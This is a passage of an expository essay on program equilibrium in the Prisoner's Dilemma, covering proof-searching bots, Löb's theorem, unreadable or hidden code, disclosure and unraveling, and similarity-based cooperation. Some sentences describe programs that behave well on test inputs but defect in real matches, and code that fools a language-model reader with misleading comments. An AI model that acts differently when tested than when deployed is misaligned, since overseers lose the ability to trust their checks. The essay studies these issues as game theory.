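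CIMCIC avoids the trap because it cooperates when it finds a proof. Both programs search for a proof of a conditional that begins "if I cooperate". DIMCID defects when it finds one, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true whatever the opponent does. Because CIMCIC cooperates, the "if" part is true and the conditional holds only if the opponent cooperates too.

CIMCIC makes its own conditional true whenever it defects, but it can't find the proof. Against DefectBot, the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates, DefectBot cooperates" is true because CIMCIC defects. If CIMCIC found a proof of the statement, it would cooperate and the statement would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. CIMCIC therefore defects against DefectBot because it can't prove a true statement.

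For a program to be safe, the "if" part of the statement it tries to prove has to name the action it takes when it finds a proof. DIMDID, which Duclaux and colleagues define by exchanging cooperation and defection in CIMCIC, follows this rule because it defects if it proves that its own defection implies the opponent's. DIMDID doesn't punish every program that has a retaliation clause, though its condition sounds like a test for one. When it finds a proof it defects, so the opponent must defect too, and DIMDID never takes advantage of a cooperator.

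DIMDID is a poor choice for other reasons. It cooperates with CIMCIC, which defects against it. Two copies of DIMDID both defect, because a proof that both will defect makes them defect, just as a proof that both will cooperate makes two copies of CIMCIC cooperate. The table shows what each program does when its budget is large.

| Program | Searches for a proof that | If it finds one | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against its copy |
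|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC | its cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| DIMCID | its cooperation implies the opponent's defection | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| DIMDID | its defection implies the opponent's defection | defects | cooperates | defects | defects |

The trap is symmetric between cooperation and defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that swapping the two actions throughout both programs also swaps them in the outcome. Swapping them in DIMCID gives a program that cooperates if it proves that its defection would imply the opponent's cooperation. With a large enough budget, that program cooperates with everyone, even DefectBot.

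### Putting another program in one's place

When people say "it would defect even if I cooperated", they mean a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something were different from how it is, rather than a material implication. Barasz and colleagues hoped that provability logic, which deals with statements such as □P, would supply "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". This approach works for CIMCIC, but DIMCID shows that a provable conditional may have nothing to do with what the opponent would do.

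The counterfactual is hard to state because a program's action follows from its code and its input. DIMCID defects against CooperateBot, so supposing that the same code cooperates with CooperateBot is a contradiction, like supposing that 7 is even. *Embedded Agency* calls counterfactuals about logically impossible cases "counterlogicals". Making the agent uncertain about its situation, as some people propose, doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can find the same spurious proof about the 95% case.

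The other way to read "if I cooperated" is to replace A with a program that cooperates. A can give B the code of CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and see how B responds, as a program called TitForTatBot does. This test always gives a definite answer, and since its condition is met, "if A cooperated, B would cooperate" can't be true merely because the "if" part is false.

However, B responds to the code it reads, and CooperateBot's code differs from A's in much more than one action. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. If FairBot tested PrudentBot by putting CooperateBot in its own place, the test would wrongly indicate that PrudentBot defects even when FairBot cooperates. The test can also miss a defector. Duclaux and colleagues include a program that defects only against exact copies of DUPOC. It cooperates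 with CooperateBot, so the test would not reveal that it defects against DUPOC.

A could choose a closer stand-in, such as its own code with an added instruction to always cooperate with B. If A is FairBot and B is PrudentBot, this gives the opposite answer. PrudentBot cooperates with the edited FairBot because it still defects against DefectBot, but PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, even though both stand-ins cooperate with PrudentBot. "Would it defect if I cooperated?" therefore has no single answer until somebody specifies which cooperating program to use.

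Halpern and Pass face a similar choice. Their theory includes a function that assigns to each situation the closest one in which a given player takes a given action. They require only that the player takes that action there, and that nothing changes if the player was already taking it. Whoever applies the theory decides everything else, including how the other players respond.

A player who hasn't yet submitted a program can choose among alternatives, and the payoff U(A′, B) gives the result of each. A program already in a match has no such choice, so its programmer must pick a stand-in to represent it acting differently. The test then shows how B treats the stand-in, a third program that isn't in the match.

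## Code that cannot be analysed

A program that reads its opponent's code may fail to prove either that the opponent will cooperate or that the opponent will defect. It must still choose an action, because the game does not let it postpone the choice. The programmer therefore has to decide in advance whether code the program cannot analyse counts as provocation.

### Why some analyses end without an answer

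No program can predict every other program. Suppose a predictor always halted and correctly reported what any program would do against any other. Someone could write a program called Contrary that runs the predictor on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what the predictor reports. The predictor would be wrong about Contrary, so no such predictor can exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops.

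A predictor can be perfect for a restricted class of programs. Barasz and colleagues define one such class, called modal agents, and two of the group wrote software that works out how modal agents play against one another. A modal agent's action depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot, which compares texts, is not. In a program game, however, a player may submit a program from outside any such class.

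Even when a program is certain to halt, its opponent may not be able to work out in time what it will do. Writing out every step of the program's run always gives a proof, but that proof may be far longer than the proof budget. Critch and colleagues point out that CUPOD, on a budget of ten characters, can't even prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and loses a point.

### Two defaults

DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and CUPOD looks for a proof that its opponent will defect. Given the same budget k, they act differently only when neither proof fits within k.

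| What a proof of up to k characters can show | DUPOC(k) | CUPOD(k) |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| The opponent defects | defects | defects |
| Neither | defects | cooperates |

CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent defects, and whatever it proves is true. Likewise, nobody can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. Without a proof, CUPOD sometimes cooperates with a defector, and DUPOC sometimes defects against a cooperator.

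A player who knows that the opponent will submit CUPOD can write a defector so complicated that no proof of k characters shows that it defects, and get a payoff of 3. The same program gets 0 against DUPOC.

A program can also use a default between these two, cooperating with probability r when its analysis fails. An unreadable defector then earns 3r points on average, which is less than the 2 points for mutual cooperation if r is below two thirds. The same limit applies to the ε-grounded simulator. With r at 0.6, an unreadable defector earns 1.8 points on average. An unreadable cooperator earns 0.8, whereas it would lose a point against DUPOC. But the program loses 0.6 points on average to every unreadable defector it meets.

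An unreadable program earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever r is, because its opponent can't respond to the difference. Programmers therefore have a reason to write readable code if they intend to cooperate and unreadable code if they intend to defect. This is the best argument for treating the absence of a proof as a provocation. It is weaker when code is unreadable by accident, or when its author doesn't know how large the reader's budget will be.

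### Two CUPODs defect

Two copies of CUPOD with large budgets both defect. Many readers of Critch and colleagues expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC, because CUPOD never exploits its opponent.

When k is large, both copies find a proof that they defect, and so they defect. The argument is the same as for two DUPOCs, with defection in place of cooperation. A short enough proof that the copies defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This disproves what Critch and colleagues call the "no-proof conjecture", the guess that both searches fail and both copies cooperate.

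With a large budget, two CUPODs defect and get 0 each, while two DUPOCs cooperate and get 2 each. When the budget is too small to hold any proof, two CUPODs cooperate and two DUPOCs defect.

This reversal is exact in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built, because swapping cooperation and defection turns DUPOC into CUPOD. So at any given budget, two CUPODs do the opposite of what two DUPOCs do.

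### DUPOC exploits CUPOD at every budget

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC and CUPOD have the same large budget, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They left the question open because the two programs are not perfect mirror images. If they were, they should take opposite actions, and DUPOC would have to be the one that defects, since nobody can exploit it. But exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof system they use. For example, if the system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof that one program plays 1 might be longer than the corresponding proof that another plays 0. One search could then succeed while its mirror image ran out of budget.

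In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It adds two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without stating which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts the same. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any proof in the system and exchange C and D throughout. The logical steps remain valid, and the axioms of arithmetic don't mention C or D. The added axiom also survives, because the system includes it in both orders. The result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length.
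2. Exchange C and D throughout DUPOC(k), including in the statement that it tries to prove. The result is CUPOD(k). By step 1, a search succeeds if and only if the exchanged search succeeds.
3. Now exchange the letters in the whole match between DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k). Each program turns into the other, so the players have merely traded places, but every action has changed to its opposite. So whatever DUPOC does, CUPOD does the opposite.
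4. Either DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects, or DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Since DUPOC is unexploitable, only the second is possible.

The first step has a technical difficulty. Statements refer to programs by code numbers, and exchanging the action symbols doesn't change a number, so a statement about DUPOC would still be about DUPOC after the exchange. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by naming each program with a number it shares with its mirror image, followed by the two action symbols in an order that shows which of the two programs is meant. Exchanging the symbols then turns the name of DUPOC into the name of CUPOD.

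DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of k characters or fewer, so each program takes its default action. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1. This result holds for every k, whereas the theorems based on Löb's theorem need k to be large.

CUPOD can't be part of any program equilibrium in which both sides always cooperate, because the player facing CUPOD(k) could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by submitting DUPOC(k).

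### Proving that a search found nothing

DUPOC fails to recognise CUPOD's cooperation because CUPOD cooperates as a result of failing to find a proof that DUPOC defects. To prove that CUPOD cooperates, DUPOC has to show that none of the strings CUPOD examined is such a proof. Checking those strings one at a time would take a proof vastly longer than k characters. A shorter argument may exist in particular cases, but Duclaux and colleagues show that no method can always fit one into k characters.

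An example is a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

1. Suppose there is such a proof. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so the proof has established something false. A sound system can't do that, so there is no such proof.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects against its copy. The statement it was trying to prove is true.
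3. Now suppose that whenever a search of k characters fails, another proof of at most k characters shows what the program does as a result. For AntiBot, that would be a proof that it defects against its copy, and step 1 has ruled this out.

So at least some failed searches take more characters to certify than the searches allowed. How many more they take is an open question about consistency. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, so showing that a search found no proof also means showing that the system has no short proof of a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite the logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, who showed that proving that no contradiction can be derived in n characters takes at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε above zero. Nobody knows whether about n characters would be enough.

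Programs with unlimited time can get around the problem by reasoning in a stronger system. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and when the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot's search fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this, so PrudentBot uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The only remedy for a program with a limited budget is a larger budget. If DUPOC had a large enough budget to check every string that CUPOD had searched, DUPOC could no longer exploit CUPOD. If CUPOD's search succeeded, both programs would defect. If it failed, DUPOC could prove the failure, and both would cooperate.

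### Cooperation has to be legible

To get DUPOC to cooperate, a program must itself cooperate in a way that DUPOC can verify within its budget. Critch and colleagues call this legible cooperation and warn that opponents written in "spaghetti code" will get no reward for cooperating.

This problem also affects ordinary-looking programs. Of the twelve programs whose matches Duclaux and colleagues worked out, DUPOC defects against five that cooperate with it. One is CUPOD, and the results for the other four assume that certain proofs of failure don't fit within the budget.

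One of the four, EBot, tests its opponent before cooperating. It runs the opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. Otherwise it runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. DUPOC passes both tests, so EBot cooperates with it. To prove that EBot cooperates, DUPOC must prove that it defects against DefectBot itself. This means proving that its own search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates finds nothing. DUPOC can't prove this within its budget, so it defects against EBot.

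Another of the four, CupodTrollBot, is only a few lines long. It searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly that of CUPOD, defects if it finds one and cooperates with everyone else. The search fails against DUPOC, so CupodTrollBot cooperates, but DUPOC can't prove that the search fails. If CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, DUPOC could verify the result with a short proof. A programmer who wants to be understood should therefore avoid making cooperation depend on an unsuccessful search.

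A reader can also search longer when its opponent's code is longer. Critch proved his theorem on cooperation between differently written programs for readers that search for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G is an increasing function. If the proof system can check its own proofs efficiently, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. This helps with long but straightforward programs. It helps little with CupodTrollBot, which is short, and it lets an opponent prolong the search by padding its code.

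### WaitFairBot

Barasz and colleagues devised a program that shows how far the problem extends. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. For each number K there is a WaitFairBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it.
- PA+K is consistent.

The second condition is true, so it doesn't change what WaitFairBot does. It does affect what others can prove about WaitFairBot, because a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates is also a proof that PA+K is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA+K can't prove its own consistency, and neither can any weaker system in the series. FairBot searches for proofs in ordinary Peano Arithmetic, so it never finds a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, and it defects. PA+K then has no proof that FairBot cooperates, so WaitFairBot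 defects too.

A FairBot that searched in PA+(K+1) would reach mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot, but not with one that has a larger K. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, in a footnote. Each modal agent reasons up to some fixed level and cannot distinguish a WaitFairBot above that level from DefectBot.

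WaitFairBot doesn't profit from this, since both sides get 0. It even defects against its own copy, because to cooperate it would need a proof in PA+K that the copy cooperates, which would amount to a proof in PA+K that PA+K is consistent. A player has little reason to submit such a program, so WaitFairBot is less useful as a model of a likely opponent than as proof that no fixed amount of reasoning lets a strict program recognise every opponent that would have cooperated.

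### Should institutions change their default before they open up?

Based on their results for DUPOC and CUPOD, Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first consider moving from CUPOD-like to DUPOC-like policies. They reason that two institutions may be cooperating mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict a defection. If they then become transparent, each may predict that the other will defect, and the prediction may come true, as it does with two CUPODs.

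We can use the payoffs to test this advice by treating a budget too small to hold any proof as a rough model of an opaque institution, and a large budget as a model of a transparent one.

| Policies | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Both CUPOD | 2 each | 0 each |
| Both DUPOC | 0 each | 2 each |
| One DUPOC, one CUPOD | 3 for DUPOC, −1 for CUPOD | 3 for DUPOC, −1 for CUPOD |

Once both institutions are transparent, the advice to switch is sound. Each institution earns more with DUPOC than with CUPOD whichever policy the other uses, so neither needs the other's promise before switching. If both switch, each earns 2 instead of 0.

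When institutions are opaque to each other, DUPOC always defects, like DefectBot, and CUPOD always cooperates, like CooperateBot, so choosing between them is the original Prisoner's Dilemma. If two cooperating institutions switched to DUPOC before opening their records, they would stop cooperating until the records were open. It would be better to switch and disclose at the same time.

The advice also assumes that disclosure makes each institution's willingness to cooperate easy to verify. Two DUPOC-like institutions that publish confusing rules are still in the opaque column and get 0. An institution that discloses its rules but keeps its CUPOD-like policy risks being exploited by a partner that has switched. Critch and colleagues conjectured this in 2022, and the proof by Duclaux and colleagues supports it for programs, but no theorem covers institutions run by people.

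### Readers that make mistakes

Proof search never gives a false answer, but it is often too slow to give any answer. One alternative is to have a language model read the code, which nearly always produces an answer, though it can be wrong. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of opponents' programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well such models predict and classify strategies from code.

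Suppose two programs each cooperate when they judge the other to be a cooperator, and each misreads the other 15% of the time. If the errors are independent, both read correctly and cooperate in about 72% of meetings (0.85 × 0.85). One program defects against a cooperator in another 25.5%, and both defect in the remaining 2% or so. At least one program therefore defects in more than a quarter of meetings, even though both are willing to cooperate.

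The 72% depends on the errors being independent. If both sides used the same reader and it always failed on both programs at once, both would read correctly in 85% of meetings. If the errors never coincided, the figure would be 70%. The average payoff is 1.7 in all three cases, because in this payoff table it depends only on the overall rate of cooperation. If each program can foresee the other's mistake and defect in response, only meetings without any error end in cooperation, and with independent errors the average falls to about 1.4.

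Random errors of this size don't remove the incentive to cooperate. A defector that readers mistake for a cooperator 15% of the time earns 0.45 on average, far less than the 1.7 a cooperator earns. If readers mistake cooperators for defectors equally often, defection earns more than cooperation only when readers are wrong more than 40% of the time.

However, a player can look for code that a particular reader gets wrong, and that reader's error rate on such code may be close to 100%. Filan describes a tournament in which many entrants submitted programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that would mean cooperation on its own, and defected otherwise. He thinks such shortcuts can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation, but admits that this one doesn't quite make sense. An opponent can defect after putting the string in a comment, which has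 no effect when the code runs.

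## A refusal to show the code

A program that can't make sense of its opponent's code can search for longer, or in a better order, and may eventually understand it. If the opponent's player withholds the code, a larger proof budget doesn't help, because there is nothing to search. The two cases also differ as evidence about the player, since code can be unreadable by accident but withholding it is normally a choice.

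DUPOC would defect against an empty file, since it couldn't prove that an unknown opponent cooperates. CUPOD would cooperate, since it couldn't prove that the opponent defects. CliqueBot would defect because an empty file doesn't match its own text. The grounded simulator would have nothing to run, so its programmer would have to write a separate rule for this case.

### If programs forgive hiding

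Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, treat refusal as a move every player may make. Their players choose commitment devices, which work like programs. Each device fixes its owner's action against each device the opponent might choose. In a "voluntary" set of devices, each player can also skip the devices and pick an ordinary action in private. The opponent's device then cannot respond differently to a player who privately cooperates and one who privately defects.

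In their example, two spouses are negotiating a divorce. Each can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, or a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive. Or a spouse can go without a lawyer and cooperate or defect privately. With the payoffs used so far, the spouse choosing the row earns:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperates privately | Defects privately |
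|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Cooperates privately** | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Defects privately** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other choice, whatever the other spouse chooses, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate. This lawyer treats refusal as provocation, so it is aggressive even towards a private spouse who would have cooperated.

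If flexible lawyers also cooperated with spouses who have no lawyer, a spouse facing one would earn 2 by hiring a flexible lawyer and 3 by defecting without a lawyer. Similarly, if programs cooperate with programs that hide their code, every exploiter hides its code and earns 3 instead of 2. Hiding code is also easier than writing a defector too complicated for the reader's proof budget, because the exploiter doesn't need to know the budget.

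The option to refuse does not by itself prevent cooperation. Kalai and his co-authors proved that a single set of voluntary devices can produce, in equilibrium, any achievable average payoffs that give both players at least what they could secure for themselves. In their construction, the two devices carry out an agreement only if both name the same one. Otherwise both players fall back on an action chosen beforehand, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection. Refusing also triggers this fallback, which gives each player a reason to take part.

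### Undetectable deviations

In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem that generalizes the case against hidden programs. In their model, a program receives a signal instead of its opponent's code. The signal assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. Full disclosure puts all the probability on the true program. When a player withholds everything, the signal is the same whatever program that player submits.

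A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that takes any action it likes against the current opponent, while the opponent's signal stays the same. The theorem says that in any pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player picks a program at random, such a player's action is a best reply to the other's action in the underlying game. The proof is short:

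1. Take a pure equilibrium in which player 1 has undetectable deviations, and let a be player 2's action.
2. Let x be player 1's best reply to a. Some program plays x and gives player 2 the same signal as before.
3. Player 2's program has no other information, so it still plays a. By switching, player 1 would get the payoff of x against a.
4. In equilibrium, no switch raises player 1's payoff. So player 1's original action was already a best reply.

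In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to either action is defection, so player 1 defects. Player 2 then gets −1 by cooperating but 0 by submitting DefectBot, so player 2 defects too. One hidden player therefore rules out cooperation in every pure equilibrium, even if the other player shows everything.

The theorem also covers players who only appear to be open. If a player shows one program and runs another, the other player can't detect deviations, so the shown code is no more useful than an empty file. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment between agents, lists code that can change after inspection as one of the difficulties for program equilibrium. Similarly, if player 2 only observes how a program behaves on certain test inputs, player 1 can submit one that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter this only if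 a program can't distinguish a test from a real match.

The theorem describes equilibria, so it doesn't predict what a particular hidden program will do. A player may hide its code for reasons unrelated to the match.

### Hidden programs that reciprocate

Suppose a program has shown its code to an opponent that shows nothing in return. A share g of such hidden opponents are reciprocators, which read the program's code and cooperate exactly when it cooperates with them. The rest defect. The payoffs are the same as for the unclassifiable opponents in the first section, so cooperating earns 3g − 1 on average and defecting earns 0. If g is above one third, a program that defects in response to a refusal scores lower on average than one that cooperates, and it causes needless conflict with every reciprocator. With g at one half, cooperating earns 0.5 on average, and each reciprocator gets 2 instead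 of 0.

That share is unlikely to last. If open programs cooperate with hidden ones, any player who hides a reciprocator can gain a point by switching to an exploiter, so g falls. A high share could persist if the players who hide their programs don't revise them, for instance because they inherited them and never examined them. A programmer would need evidence of this before relying on a high share.

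The calculation also requires that the hidden opponent can read the other program's code. If neither can read the other's code, they are playing the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting is better whatever the value of g.

That last conclusion is specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose they each earn 2 if both hunt the stag, a hunter who hunts it alone earns −1, and hunting hares always earns 1. Neither can read the other's program. If a share g of hidden opponents hunt the stag, hunting it earns 3g − 1 on average, as before. But the alternative now earns 1 instead of 0, so hunting the stag is worthwhile once g reaches two thirds.

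This threshold is higher, but the cooperation is more stable. The best reply to a stag hunter is to hunt the stag, which earns 2 instead of 1, so a hidden player gains nothing by swapping a cooperative program for a defector. Cooperation between hidden programs in a stag hunt is therefore consistent with the theorem on undetectable deviations. If g starts above two thirds, players gain by switching to the stag and g rises. If it starts below, g falls. A program that hunted hares whenever its opponent hid its code would get 1 where it could often have had 2. It would also have no exploiters to guard against, because a hare hunter gains nothing when the other player hunts the stag alone.

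### Why a cooperator would want readers

How suspicious a refusal is depends on who else would refuse. Cooperative players often gain by being readable, even when they can't read the other side. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI system from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her money and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without further information, Alice expects the AI to defect and leaves her money in the bank.

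Bobble then shares enough of the code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and see what it does. The AI can't react to being run this way. This creates a new equilibrium in which Bobble's AI cooperates 93% of the time, and Alice pays for the check in five cases out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Both would have gained nothing if Alice had been unable to check.

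In this equilibrium, the chance of defection is the price of the check divided by $100,000. A $1,000 check would reduce it to 1%. If the check cost more than $20,000, it would not be worth buying and Alice would go back to refusing. Bobble therefore benefits from making its code cheap to examine. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), a later paper on the same kind of game, mentions that a player who wants to be trusted might make its program easier to understand or pay part of the reader's costs.

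The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published a more general argument in 1981, known as unraveling. According to *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), the result is that, under a range of conditions, players who can verifiably disclose information behave as if all of it were public.

Suppose five programs cooperate 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the time, whatever their opponent does. Their opponent reads any code it can and cooperates as often as it expects the other program to. If all five are hidden, it expects the average rate of 50%, so the players with the 100% and 75% programs do better by showing them. The three programs still hidden average 25%, so the player with the 50% program shows it too. The last two average 12.5%, so the player with the 25% program does the same. Only the program that always defects stays hidden,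 so an opponent that defects against hidden programs harms no cooperative program.

### Where the argument for disclosure fails

Unraveling requires that showing the code is free, that everyone can do it, and that the reader won't use it to do harm. If any of these conditions fails, the code of some cooperative players stays hidden too.

Some players may be unable to show their code. Suppose that, of 100 players, 10 are reciprocators who can't show their code, 15 are exploiters who hide theirs, and 75 are cooperators who show theirs. Among the 25 whose code is hidden, g is 0.4, so cooperating with them earns 0.2 points on average. But a program that cooperated with them would tempt the other 75 to hide their code and exploit that program. If all 75 did, g would drop to 0.1 and cooperating would lose 0.7 points on average. The 10 reciprocators would benefit from proving that they can't show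 their code, but an exploiter would make the same claim.

Disclosure may also reduce a player's payoff. Against a program that punishes refusal, a cooperator that shows its code gains 2 points before this loss, so it will show the code if the loss is less than 2. A player that would lose 2.5 keeps its code hidden, and both sides get 0.

An owner who shows commercial code to every opponent also puts its legal protection at risk. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for source code. The law protects information only if it is not generally known, is valuable for that reason, and has an owner who takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. But an outsider can't check whether code qualifies without seeing it. The article cites a dispute over breathalyser software that its maker treated as proprietary, although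 the code turned out to consist mostly of general algorithms, which arguably would not have qualified as trade secrets.

A reader may also use what it learns against an honest player. This concern is weak within a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can submit DUPOC, which nobody can exploit even after reading it. It matters more when the code reveals something useful elsewhere. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and war follows if country 2 rejects it. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors check, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 won't launch a surprise attack on a guess, because attacking the wrong place would hurt it more than attacking the right one would help, but an inspection would show it which place to attack.

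Country 2 therefore refuses inspection even when its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little for a strong country 2 to accept, and they fight. Both countries suffer losses in a war that they could have avoided by sharing one fact, and country 2's refusal doesn't indicate whether it planned to attack.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies voluntary disclosure, an economic version of the problem. An employer who knew everything about a worker could offer terms barely better than no job, so the worker prefers to keep some information private. In some equilibria, having hard evidence to disclose can even leave the informed side worse off than having none. Kovařík and his co-authors similarly find games in which the ability to run the other player's program harms both sides, because cooperation depends on privacy.

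Finally, unraveling requires readers who draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where senders with private information chose what to disclose to receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. People who write programs may make the same mistake. Writing an explicit rule for refusals at least forces them to consider in advance what a refusal implies.

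### Disclosing on conditions

Country 2 would admit inspectors if country 1 were bound not to use what they found. DiGiovanni and Clifton build this exchange into the devices that players submit. Each device chooses an action and whether to disclose its owner's private information, and both choices can depend on the other player's device. A device discloses only to devices in the agreed set and punishes any other without disclosing anything. In the war example, country 2's device would open its bases to inspectors only if country 1's device committed country 1 to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone.

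With such devices, players can reach any efficient equilibrium outcome that gives each of them at least what they could expect while being punished. Keeping the information from a defector matters for this result. Some earlier devices disclosed it to everybody, which left the punishing player open to exploitation and made fewer outcomes possible.

Devices that recognise only an agreed set of programs have CliqueBot's weakness, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also extended the grounded simulator into a program that tests how others behave. It usually simulates the other programs to check whether they disclose and cooperate, but occasionally discloses or cooperates without checking. A shared random signal makes all copies skip their checks at the same depth of simulation, so the chain of simulations ends even with more than two players. The signal doesn't reveal the depth, so a program can't use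 it to tell a simulation from the real match.

A deviator can gain a little against this program, as it can against the grounded simulator. If u is the highest payoff in the game and ε is the chance of skipping a check, the deviator gains at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) on average. When the highest payoff is 3, this limit is about 0.06 points for ε = 0.01 and 0.70 points for ε = 0.1.

The opponent must read a device's code to learn its conditions, but the same code may contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest writing programs in modules, so that a player can show the part that makes decisions and withhold the part that stores private information. They also suggest putting copies of both programs in a secure box. The copies read each other in full but can report only the resulting actions and whatever the devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box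 deletes its contents. A player would still need assurance that the copy in the box is the program the opponent will run.

### Proving one property

Even a strict reader doesn't need the whole code. DUPOC uses only one fact about its opponent, that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC. A player who could prove that fact while keeping the rest private would satisfy the same standard. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing why.

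The theorem on undetectable deviations indicates that a proof helps only if a player who switched to a defecting program could no longer supply it. A proof that the player's program cooperates with yours meets this condition, but a proof that it passed a standard set of tests does not, because a program can pass the tests and still defect in the match.

Kalai and his co-authors give an example of a contract with a hidden part. Two players want the same indivisible item. Each signs a contract and attaches a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The contract gives the item to one player if both numbers have the same count of prime factors, and to the other if the counts differ. In practice, nobody can work out the count from the number, but whoever made the number can prove the count later by revealing the factors. A player who picks two or three with equal probability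 has an even chance of getting the item, whatever the other does. Both players can read the whole rule, but each hides their own count, which the other could otherwise exploit.

### A single number instead of the code

A program may need even less than a proof. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave each program a single number measuring how differently the two programs make the decision. The number might come from a mediator, or the players might know that both programs come from the same code base.

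In their simplest example, each player submits only a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it sees is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and both programs always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount x. Its own program now cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because the threshold has dropped by x and the gap has grown by x. The other program cooperates with probability 1 − x. In the payoff table from the first section, the deviator earns

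3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x,

which is less than 2. Raising the threshold by x earns only 2 − 3x, so neither player gains by moving. The signal doesn't guarantee full cooperation, though. Any equal thresholds between 0 and 1 are also an equilibrium, and so is mutual defection.

The signal must be hard to fake. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure for itself, even if the measure takes only two values. If the measure is uninformative, the only equilibria are those of the original game, just as when the code is hidden.

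They also trained neural networks to play a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. When two networks learned only to do as well as possible against each other, they ended up defecting, and the average score over 26 runs was about −5.3. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.8. The networks cooperated almost fully after practising, then lost some of that cooperation while training against each other.

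### How much a program has to see

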